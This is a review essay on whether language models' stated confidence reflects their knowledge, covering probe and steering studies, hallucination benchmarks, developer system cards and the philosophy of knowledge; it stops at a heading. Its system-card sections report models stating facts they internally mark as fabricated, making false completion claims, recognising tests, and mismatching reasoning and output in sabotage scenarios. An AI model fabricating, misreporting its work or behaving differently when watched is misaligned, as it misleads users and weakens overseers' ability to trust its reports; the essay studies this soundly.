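Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of overconfidence in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B. They used cases where replacing a wrong answer with the correct one lowered confidence to estimate how much each connection between the models' components contributed to the tendency to give high confidence scores.

Removing the top 3,000 connections in each model, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the leaning by 74% to 79%. In further tests, the most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers. In Qwen, eight of the ten most important components for one set of questions were also among the top ten for two other sets.

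Zhao and colleagues infer that these components impose high confidence by default, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct. The overlap between question sets only weakly supports this, because components that merely write out an estimate made elsewhere would also be the same for every subject. Stronger evidence is that replacing a model's wrong answer with another wrong answer had nearly the same effect as replacing it with the correct one. This suggests that the models responded to whether the answer was the one they had given.

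Counteracting the ten most important components reduced calibration error on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 in Llama. An overconfident model would also improve on this measure if it stated lower confidence in every answer, so the gain doesn't show that the models became better at recognising their errors. In Llama, the steering strength with the lowest calibration error had a worse Brier score (0.161) than a slightly weaker setting (0.146). The stronger steering may have removed useful differences in confidence between answers.

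### Being right and being ready to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the signal stored just after the answer mainly reflects whether the model would keep its answer, rather than the chance that the answer is right.

He had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". He then tested how well the stated confidence predicted that decision and whether the answer was right. It predicted the decision better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt. For token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

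Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions better than its correctness even if it were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer below 60% confidence, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for, in the four models that answered without written reasoning. The remainder still predicted the models' decisions, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness at about chance, with a median of 0.49.

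The activations of Gemma 4 31B showed a similar split. Just after the answer, before the model had read anything about a later decision, a probe predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the signal appeared only once there was an answer to evaluate. Kumaran then removed from the stated-confidence direction whatever it shared with the token-probability direction. Steering Gemma towards low confidence along the remainder made it abstain more often, which showed that the signal also affects behaviour.

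The results leave open whether the signal is a readiness to commit or a mistaken estimate of correctness. A model that wrongly rates its answer as probably true will also be ready to commit to it. Kumaran compared the signal with the truth, so his tests can't separate the two cases, and he accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence. Users get a poor guide to the truth either way, but developers would need to know which case applies to decide whether to improve the model's estimate or connect its report to a better estimate.

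### Information about accuracy that the number leaves out

The model's activations may already contain a better estimate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. They asked each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the share of right answers from activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with this share.

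Miao and Ungar trained another probe to predict the confidence that the model would state if asked only to rate its chances. The two probes used almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, 0 means right angles and −1 means opposite directions. They conclude that the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it when stating its confidence.

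For each question, an external program then linked the two signals by steering the stated confidence towards the first probe's estimate. On competition mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. This confirms that the activations contain useful information and that steering can change the stated confidence. It doesn't show that the models could link the two signals themselves. A developer with access to the probe could also show its estimate directly to the user.

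Right angles are also weaker evidence of separation than they seem. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and quite different probes can predict equally well. To check for this, Miao and Ungar compared ten directions for each signal instead of one, and the two groups were still about as far apart as random ones. But another way of computing the directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chances.

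With the same method, the similarity fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute this reversal to reasoning, which they think disrupts the confidence signal. However, their prompt told the model to write its confidence before the solution, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore can't have caused the reversal, though the wording of the task may have.

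### Whether the findings conflict

The studies examined different points in the process and compared the stated confidence with different things.

| Study | Point examined | Signal examined | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Before the answer | Share of 50 attempts that are right | Similarity to stated-confidence direction below 0.04 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Before the answer | Expected agreement among ten answers | Correlation with stated confidence 0.086 |
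| Kumaran and colleagues | Just after the answer | Stated confidence | 38% of variation explained |
| Kumaran | Just after the answer | Later decision, and correctness | AUROC 0.94 and 0.66 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Just before the number | Leaning towards high scores | 74–79% lost without the top connections |

A model can evaluate an answer it has written, but before answering it can only forecast how it will do. The weak links found before the answer therefore don't rule out a stored signal after it. The correlation of 0.086 is particularly hard to interpret because the probes of Ghosh and colleagues predicted agreement among answers, not correctness. Rescaling the signals separately for each model and question set raised the correlation to 0.83, mostly because some sets were harder than others. Neither figure measures how well the signals agree on questions of similar difficulty.

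Timing can't explain everything, because in Gemma 4 the directions for correctness and for the later decision were at right angles even after the model had answered. The "sophisticated self-evaluation" in Gemma 3 is also hard to reconcile with the components in the small models that respond little to correctness. Model size may explain some of this difference. A model may also first store a partly informative evaluation, with later layers then raising the stated confidence.

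Stated confidence probably often reflects a real internal state, but that state tracks the model's commitment to its answer better than it tracks whether the answer is correct. This supports the first view only in part, and it counts against the idea that models pick a number just to suit the type of question. It also fits the third view, though only one of these studies provides much evidence about training. On Miao and Ungar's four sets of questions, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence averaged 45% to 52%, while the post-trained version's averaged 88%. A steering direction taken from the pretrained version could still lower the post-trained version's figure to 11%, so post-training had apparently raised stated confidence without removing the mechanism behind it.

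### How a familiar name can lead to a false answer

A model might commit to a wrong answer because it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do I Know This Entity?* using sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that break a model's activations into many features. Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can often tell what each one responds to.

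The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They treated a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Across all four categories, some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. In the smaller model, for example, "Michael Jordan" activated a known-name feature, while the misspelt "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-name feature.

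Steering with these features changed whether the model answered. Across 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-name feature had a smaller effect overall, but it could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The interventions were strong, about twice the usual size of the activations, and had less effect in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

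Ferrando and colleagues found the features using autoencoders trained on the pretrained model, but the features also controlled refusals in the post-trained version. Post-training seems to have taught the model to decline by using a recognition signal it already had.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known names suppress them. If the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question, the known-name features may still suppress the default, and the model guesses. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he had not written.

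Recognising a name is thus partly separate from recalling facts about it, though in Gemma the unknown-name feature also weakened the attention that normally carries facts from the name to the answer. Familiarity might raise stated confidence just as it suppresses refusals, which would help explain why confidence follows commitment more closely than truth. This link is still a guess, because the experiments measured refusals and invented facts, not stated confidence.

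### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5

Most of this evidence comes from small or medium-sized open models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes an analysis of a more capable model using a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activations at each token into a short description in words. An investigator program based on Claude used this tool to look for cases where the model's internal representations did not match its visible reasoning or contained information it had not written down.

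A recurring finding was what Anthropic calls "fabrication awareness." When the model invented facts, the tool's descriptions indicated that it internally represented them as fabrications. If the descriptions are accurate, the model had information that its readers needed and did not give it to them. Haiku's answer about Karpathy would be a different kind of error, because a familiar name may have suppressed the model's tendency to decline, and there was no sign that it represented the answer as false.

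Anthropic also reports that Opus 5 surprisingly often presented an answer confidently despite being unsure of it, or gave a different answer from the one it had decided on. This evidence comes from repeated automated summaries of more than a million transcripts from the model's training, not from its activations. The finding concerns a mismatch between the model's written reasoning and its final answer, so it depends on how well that reasoning reflects the underlying computation.

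The activations behind the findings about fabrication came from an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic released. Anthropic mostly analysed transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and it gives no count of fabrications with and without the internal sign. The results therefore can't show how often Opus 5 internally represents its fabrications as fabricated.

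The tool's fluent text can also mislead by suggesting a more definite thought than the activations contain. Activations carry information about the surrounding text, so a description such as "made-up figure" might reflect how the passage looks rather than a check against the model's knowledge. The descriptions can also reveal internal states that are wrong. In one case, they suggested that the model was treating a destructive action as approved by the user, although the transcript contained no approval. To test the finding about fabrication, researchers could suppress the relevant activations and see whether the model became less likely to admit, when asked, that it had invented the facts.

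### Reading, sampling and asking

Someone who only wants to catch errors doesn't need to know how a model produces its number, and can compare the available signals by results. One alternative to asking is to sample several answers and measure semantic entropy, which indicates how widely the answers differ in meaning. Researchers first group answers that mean the same thing, then compute

semantic entropy = −sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × log of that share).

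If ten answers about Henry Feilden all mean "architect", the entropy is 0. If seven mean "architect" and three mean "politician", it is 0.61 with natural logarithms, and if all ten have different meanings, it is 2.30. Grouping answers by meaning keeps "an architect" and "he designed buildings" from counting as disagreement.

On a set of 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found agreement among samples more informative than stated confidence. A probe ranked between the two, with a resolution of 0.052 and a Brier score of 0.152. The models were small and from a single family, so the ranking may not hold for other models.

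The probe did nearly as well as sampling, and once trained, it needs only one pass over the question, while sampling needs several full answers. But training a probe requires examples and access to activations, and for factual questions, much of what it detects may come from the question's wording. Sampling works with any model that can answer repeatedly. Its main weakness is that it can't distinguish a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer from one that knows the right answer. A probe trained directly on correctness might detect some of these errors, but it could miss any that aren't reflected in the activations.

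Most users judge a model's confidence by how firmly it words its answer. *MetaFaith* (2025) measures how well that wording matches the model's internal confidence. A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0.5 means the two are unrelated, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) explains. When the prompt did not mention uncertainty, every model tested scored close to or below 0.5. Asking the models to express uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but even with the best prompts, the models often failed to hedge when their internal confidence was low.

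### Experiments that would settle it

A decisive experiment would need to separate correctness from commitment in a single model. Researchers could pair right and wrong answers that the model gives equally consistently and is equally ready to stand by, about names it recognises equally well. Just after the wrong answer, they would replace only the component of the model's activations along the correctness direction with the same component from the right answer. If the stated confidence rose, and copying along random directions had no such effect, stated confidence would depend on information about correctness. If it changed only when they copied the component associated with commitment, it would mainly reflect the model's readiness to stand by the answer.

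Researchers could find out what training contributes by repeating the test on the model after pretraining, after preference training, and after training with a calibration reward like the one Damani and colleagues used. If the third view is right, probes should find similar information about correctness at every stage, but the influence of that information on the stated number should change with the reward. If the first view is right, the influence should be clear even before any training on confidence. Sceptics about special access would expect an outside model, given the same questions and answers, to predict correctness as well as the probes do at every stage.

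## How accurate the reports of current frontier models are

Few outsiders can examine the activations of frontier models, the most capable current systems, so most of the evidence about them is behavioural. Testers look at how often a model answers correctly, when it declines to answer, and whether it describes its own work accurately. Some results come from independent evaluators who give many models the same test. Many others come from developers who tested their own models and published the results.

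### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, provides a useful independent comparison. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, ranging from tax and law to health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for the leading models. Each question has a short, exact answer. For example, one asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

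The models have no search tool or documents. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. Answering is therefore also a self-report, because it implies that the model knows the answer.

The main result is the net score:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. It uses the rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a confidence threshold of 50%, so answering raises a model's score on average whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

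Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

This formula leaves out right answers, so the rate measures what a model does when it fails to get a question right, not how often its answers are wrong. On its own, the rate can be very misleading. Suppose three models are each asked 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
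|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 29% |
| B | 70 | 18 | 12 | 52 | 60% | 20% |
| C | 2 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 1% | 33% |

Model B makes fewer errors than Model A and answers many more questions correctly, but it has a worse hallucination rate. This is because the rate divides a model's errors by the number of questions it failed to answer correctly, and Model B has fewer of those. Model C has a very low hallucination rate but is nearly useless. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the last column, which Artificial Analysis does not list among its main measures but which readers can calculate from them.

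The net score also has a weakness. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. But even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

### From November 2025 to October 2026

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions' scores are not directly comparable, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

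The table shows results per 100 questions. Artificial Analysis published some of the figures, and the rest follow from those figures and its definitions. For example, Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% mean that it got about 59 questions right and 5 wrong.

| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
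| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36 | 31 | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2025 | 39 | 49 | −10 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16 | 22 | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59 | 5 | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68 | 22 | 46 | 69% | 24% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, yet more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. Fable 5.1 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus had, although it makes fewer errors on a newer, harder set of questions, where it has the highest accuracy of any model. But it answers nearly every question, so about a quarter of its answers are wrong, compared with about one in fourteen of Carbon's.

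Carbon's figures are good evidence that it tends to abstain on questions it would get wrong. It gives a definite answer to about 63 questions in 100 and gets 93% of those right. If it chose which questions to answer at random, it would presumably also get about 93% right when forced to answer all of them, but no model gets more than 68%. If Carbon knows no more than Fable 5.1, it would get at most 68 of the 100 right, which leaves at most 9 correct answers among the 37 questions it declined, or about a quarter. The gap between 93% and 25% is much larger than the differences in the earlier abstention study from Google DeepMind. This calculation ignores partly correct answers and assumes a limit on how much Carbon knows, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

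Another Gemini model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since its net score is not among the top three, it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly. It may know less than Carbon, or it may skip questions it could answer correctly. The benchmark can't show which, because models never have to answer the questions they skip.

On short factual questions, the best models have become fairly dependable at deciding whether to answer, though Carbon is much more dependable than Fable 5.1. This holds when the prompt asks for caution, which most users' prompts don't. Dependability may also vary by subject. In Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health.

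The improvement doesn't settle which of the three views explains why the models abstain. Developers may have trained for this kind of grading, and Artificial Analysis released 600 of the original questions, which they could have used. But memorising the public questions doesn't explain the scores, because across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 correlate at 0.991 and differ by 0.2 points on average.

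### What developers find in their own models

In Anthropic's own tests on the public AA-Omniscience questions, Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Opus 4.8 but was less cautious about answering. Its net score was 49, still below those of the company's two Mythos models. Compared with Opus 4.8, its accuracy was 11% higher and its share of wrong answers was 6% higher. If both figures are percentages of all the questions, Opus 5 abstained on 17 fewer questions in 100 and gained 5 points on the net score.

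Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If one wrong answer harms a user as much as three right answers help, the change is worth 11 − 3 × 6 = −7 points to that user. A lawyer checking citations might reasonably prefer the older model, while someone brainstorming for a quiz would prefer the newer one.

Anthropic's test of overconfidence measures how a model acts. A teammate shows the model a command that doesn't work, for an unfamiliar program, and asks for something similar. The model should read the documentation before running a command that could change the system. Opus 5 did better than all of Anthropic's earlier models and scored close to the top of the five-point scale. This shows that it checks when the documentation is at hand and guessing is risky, but it is little evidence of what the model does when it can rely only on its memory.

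Another test has a flaw similar to the hallucination rate's. The model investigates a failing computing job and decides whether to take a machine out of service. Opus 5 reached the right conclusion every time, but the right decision is always to leave the machine alone, so a model that is reluctant to act also does well. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 beat the more capable Mythos 5 because it was more reluctant to act, not because it investigated more thoroughly.

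MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests honesty directly. Testers get the model to state what it believes, then check whether it contradicts that belief when a user or the operator's instructions pressure it to. On 904 public test prompts, Opus 5 contradicted itself slightly more often than Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Sonnet 5, and less often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's earlier results for Mythos Preview, gives that model's honesty rate as 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for Opus 4.6. With about 900 prompts, a rate near 95% has a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points, so small differences between the best models could be due to chance.

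MASK tests whether pressure makes a model misstate its beliefs, by comparing one of the model's statements with another. It doesn't test whether those beliefs are true or how sure the model should be of them, so a good score isn't evidence that a model knows what it knows. A model that mistakenly believes Henry Feilden was an architect, and keeps saying so under pressure, would pass.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's latest flagship model scored 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, where lower is better, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This appears to be the benchmark that the same announcement describes as measuring misleading claims about the model's own capabilities. Hallucination here would then mean, for instance, claiming to have run code when the model has no way of running any, rather than getting a fact wrong. The result is encouraging for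 statements such as "I can do this", but it comes from OpenAI's own testing and doesn't show whether Astra recognises gaps in its factual knowledge. OpenAI's benchmark tables for Astra include no AA-Omniscience score, and no OpenAI model is in the top three of version 1.1 of that benchmark for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

Anthropic has tested the same weakness with two sets of 500 prompts. In one set the task needs a tool that the model doesn't have, and in the other the prompt refers to an attachment that isn't there. A reliable model would report the missing tool or attachment. Such reports ought to be the easiest to get right, because the model can check the prompt without any introspection.

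Another problem with the developers' tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI names this awareness as a limit on what its alignment evaluations can show in the system card for Astra. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Opus 5 before its release, asked models to tell transcripts of real use from synthetic copies. Opus 5 picked correctly in 95% of pairs, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI also found mismatches between the models' reasoning and their output in 1.6% of cases for Opus 5 and 15.6% for Mythos 5. These results are valuable because they come from outside the developers, but they are based on scenarios about sabotaging safety research and may not apply to ordinary questions.

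### Forecasting success and claiming to have finished

When people hand a whole task to a model, they also rely on its estimate beforehand that it can do the task and its statement afterwards that it has done it.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models they tested were overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Those models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model learns from its difficulties during a task.

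*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) compared forecasts with later judgements in two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before attempting each question, the model estimated its chance of solving it. It then answered the question and, when shown its answer in a separate prompt, estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions came from a trivia set, a collection of real mathematical problems and a set of logic puzzles.

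| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

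The clearest gain was in Claude's judgement of its own mathematics. It could not predict at all which problems it would solve, but after trying them it could judge its solutions quite well. On logic puzzles its judgement got worse after answering, which Kale takes as a sign that long reasoning can create false certainty. Most of the other changes in AUROC are within the margin of error.

The calibration errors on mathematics and logic may partly come from the set-up. Kale capped output at 450 tokens, which is short for written reasoning on a hard problem. If the cap cut off some solutions, a model that expected enough room would look more overconfident than it was. The discrimination figures matter more in practice, and they are far below what a manager would want before assigning a task. At 0.7, if we pair a task the model completed with one it failed, the completed task gets the lower forecast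 in about three pairs out of ten.

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type. Confidence was highest for invented facts, averaging 84% before answering and 76% afterwards. This is partly due to how the categories were defined. The annotators counted an error as an invented fact if the model stated it confidently, and as a knowledge gap if the model lacked the information or openly wavered between alternatives.

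There is less evidence about how accurately models report that they have finished a task. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 defines a false completion claim as saying that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Anthropic looks for such claims in an automated audit of about 3,200 test investigations per model, in which a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. The result is an average score out of 10. Readers can use it to compare Claude models, but not to work out how many of a model's "done" messages are false.

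In a related test that was closer to ordinary work, Anthropic gave models a small body of code and a dataset to analyse, with a flaw planted in the data or in the code that handled it. In one version, the code silently replaced broken measurements with zeros. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 pointed out the problem in every case. This shows that current models don't blindly pass on bad results, but the flaws were obvious, so it doesn't show that the models catch subtle errors, including their own.

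Independent benchmarks have begun to penalise false statements in finished work. Artificial Analysis runs one based on 120 private legal tasks from the company Harvey, in which a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This benchmark tests the document, not the model's account of it. Before relying on that account, users would need to know how often claims such as "the tests pass" or "I checked every citation" are false in long tasks, preferably from someone other than the developer. Neither Anthropic's audit nor the legal benchmark measures this, so for now users have to check such claims themselves.

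### Changes of wording, language and time

The evidence on wording still comes mainly from small models. Ghosh and colleagues found near-zero correlations between confidence formats in models with at most 7 billion parameters. Their pretrained 7-billion-parameter model was even less informative. When asked to choose one of five confidence labels, it gave a usable reply at least 99% of the time, but it almost always used just two of them, "certain" and "no idea". Larger models may well be more consistent across wordings, but the tests of frontier models described here don't establish this. Kale used one wording for each judgement. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times with some models and got almost the same scores, which rules out random variation but not an effect of the prompt.

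Kale tested a change of language more thoroughly by translating all the questions and prompts into Marathi, a language of western India. Calibration changed little. The largest increase in error was 0.051, for Claude's forecasts on trivia, and several of GPT-5.4's errors changed by 0.02 or less. The models apparently assess themselves in much the same way when asked about the same facts in a different language.

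The results were much worse on 201 new questions that native speakers wrote from Marathi news reports about local events, such as which city a regional party leader was visiting in 2023. The calibration error of Claude's forecasts rose from 0.122 on translated trivia to 0.378, and GPT-5.4's rose from 0.205 to 0.421. Their AUROCs were 0.558 and 0.521, so the forecasts were barely better than chance at separating the questions each model would get right from those it would get wrong. When the models judged a finished answer instead, the AUROCs rose only to 0.616 and 0.579.

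One possible reason is that such questions don't look difficult. A question about a politician's travels resembles thousands that a model can answer, and differs only in that the model lacks the fact. If so, the models were relying more on how questions look than on what they could recall, as sceptics about privileged access would expect. Kale cautions that the two sets differ in more than locality. For example, the translated questions are familiar trivia, while the local ones concern news. Until someone compares matched sets, stated confidence about local or obscure facts deserves little trust, even from a model that does well on standard trivia.

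Facts also change after a model's training ends, so a model that knew the right answer last year may now confidently give an outdated one. These tests barely cover this problem. Fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions depend on information first published in 2025, the year of the launch, and Kale chose events from before the models' training cut-offs. A suitable test would ask about things that often change, such as officeholders, prices or software versions, and check whether the model's confidence falls as more time passes since its cut-off.

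The models also change, often within months. A user who had learned how far to trust Opus 4.8's answers would have had to learn this again for Opus 5, which knows more, declines less often and gives more wrong answers.

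## Whether knowledge is a basic state

Benchmarks such as AA-Omniscience count a right answer as a sign that a model knows something. Most philosophers think knowledge requires more than a right answer, because a lucky guess can also be right. They disagree about what else it requires, and whether a model's statement "I know this" is true depends on the answer.

### Justified true belief and attempts to repair it

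On the traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she is justified in believing it. The justification requirement rules out lucky guesses. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. In fact Jones is driving a rented car, and Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but he doesn't seem to know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) quotes a much older example of the problem from the eighth-century Indian philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty people see a mirage, believe there is water ahead,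 and find some under a rock at that spot.

A language model could easily be in Smith's position. Suppose a model confuses Henry Feilden with another politician with the same surname, and so answers "politician". A benchmark would mark the answer correct, but the model got it right by coincidence.

Reliabilism replaces justification with the requirement that the belief came from a reliable process, one that yields mostly true beliefs. This suits machines, since nobody has to decide whether a model has reasons. But it has counterexamples too. A driver passes through a county full of barn fronts that look like real barns from the road, and happens to look at the only real one. His eyesight is reliable and his belief is true, yet most people hesitate to say that he knows he is seeing a barn. Some philosophers add that the belief must be safe, so that it could not easily have been false. They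 then have to explain what "easily" means without relying on prior judgements about who knows what.

In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general method for constructing such counterexamples. One starts with any set of conditions, other than truth, that a false belief could meet. One then describes a false belief that meets them and changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The model that confused two men is an example. Its usually dependable memory failed, but its belief was true because the two men happened to have the same job.

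### What "primitive" can mean

Failures like these have led some philosophers to call knowledge primitive. "Primitive" has at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. It can mean that knowledge cannot be analyzed into parts such as belief, truth and justification. It can mean that some knowledge is present before learning, as some psychologists claim about infants' grasp of solid objects. Or it can mean that knowledge consists of basic inner symbols from which a mind builds everything else, a view that the philosopher Mark Bickhard attacks.

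Language models show why we need to separate the senses of "basic". A model's parameters start out as random numbers, so it knows no facts before training. Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma that respond to familiar names, and someone might argue that these features work like basic symbols. Neither point affects whether *knowing* can be analysed.

### Williamson's case

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson made the best-known case that knowledge can't be broken down into more basic parts, such as belief and truth. His later summary, *Knowledge First* (2014), treats knowing as a state that a person can be in only if the proposition is true. Seeing and remembering are similar, since nobody can see that it is raining when it isn't. Williamson still counts knowing as a mental state, which means that a person's state of mind depends partly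 on the world outside her head.

His argument against analysing knowledge begins with past failures: definitions grew more complicated, but counterexamples kept defeating them. He also sees no reason to have expected success. Knowledge requires true belief, but it doesn't follow that knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nothing can be added to being coloured to get red, except redness itself.

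Williamson then reverses the usual order of explanation and explains belief in terms of knowledge. On his account, people have faculties whose function is to produce knowledge, and they produce mere belief when something goes wrong. Believing is related to knowing as trying is to doing. He also identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so the probability of a claim for her depends on her knowledge.

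Research on how people and animals understand minds gives some support to the view that knowledge is basic. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, cites evidence that children can tell knowledge from ignorance before they can tell true belief from error. He also describes a 2019 experiment in which rhesus macaques watched a person see fruit go into one of two boxes. While the person's view was blocked, either the box opened and closed, or the fruit moved out and straight back in. The monkeys looked longer, as if surprised, when the person then reached into the wrong box, but only if the fruit had not moved. The person would have had the same true belief in both cases, so the monkeys seem to have been tracking something closer to knowledge. The experimenters interpret it more cautiously, as a simple relation of awareness. Even if the *concept* of knowledge comes first in the mind,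 the state itself could still have parts.

Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew, who reply to Williamson in the same volume, think the traditional view better explains why knowledge requires belief. On that view, everyone who knows something believes it because knowledge is a kind of belief, just as all cats are mammals because cats are a kind of mammal. They accept that knowledge may have no neat definition, but don't think this makes it more fundamental than experience or justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no very straightforward argument for Williamson's position, which rests mostly on how much it helps to explain. Its most important application to reports about knowledge is his argument about whether people can always tell what they know.

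### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Many philosophers have thought that a person who knows something can tell that she does, at least if she reflects. Williamson calls a state "luminous" if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, and he argues that knowing is not luminous. His argument relies on a series of cases that change very gradually. For example, suppose a woman learned at school that Elizabeth I died in 1603, forgets it over fifty years, and considers every day whether she knows the date.

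1. On the first day she knows the date, and on the last day she doesn't.
2. Her memory fades so slowly that she can't tell her state on one day from her state on the next.
3. If she knows on some day that a condition holds, it still holds the next day. Otherwise she would be almost as confident of it the next day and be wrong, which would make her confidence too unreliable for knowledge. This is the margin-for-error principle.
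4. Whenever she knows the date, she also knows that she knows it.

She knows the date on the first day, so by premise 4 she knows that she knows it. It follows from premise 3 that she still knows the date on the second day. Repeating these steps shows that she knows the date on the last day, which contradicts premise 1. Williamson rejects premise 4, so on some day she knows the date without being in a position to know that she does.

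Critics mainly attack premise 3, which assumes that her confidence that she knows could outlast her knowledge, at least briefly. If the two were parts of a single state, they would end together, and her confidence on the last day of knowing would be perfectly reliable. This objection is good for some states, such as pain, which may partly consist in being inclined to judge that one is in pain. It is less convincing for knowledge, which also depends on facts outside the person. In language models, confidence and knowledge seem even less closely connected, because Kumaran and colleagues traced Gemma's stated confidence to an evaluation that appears only after the answer.

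### The unmarked clock

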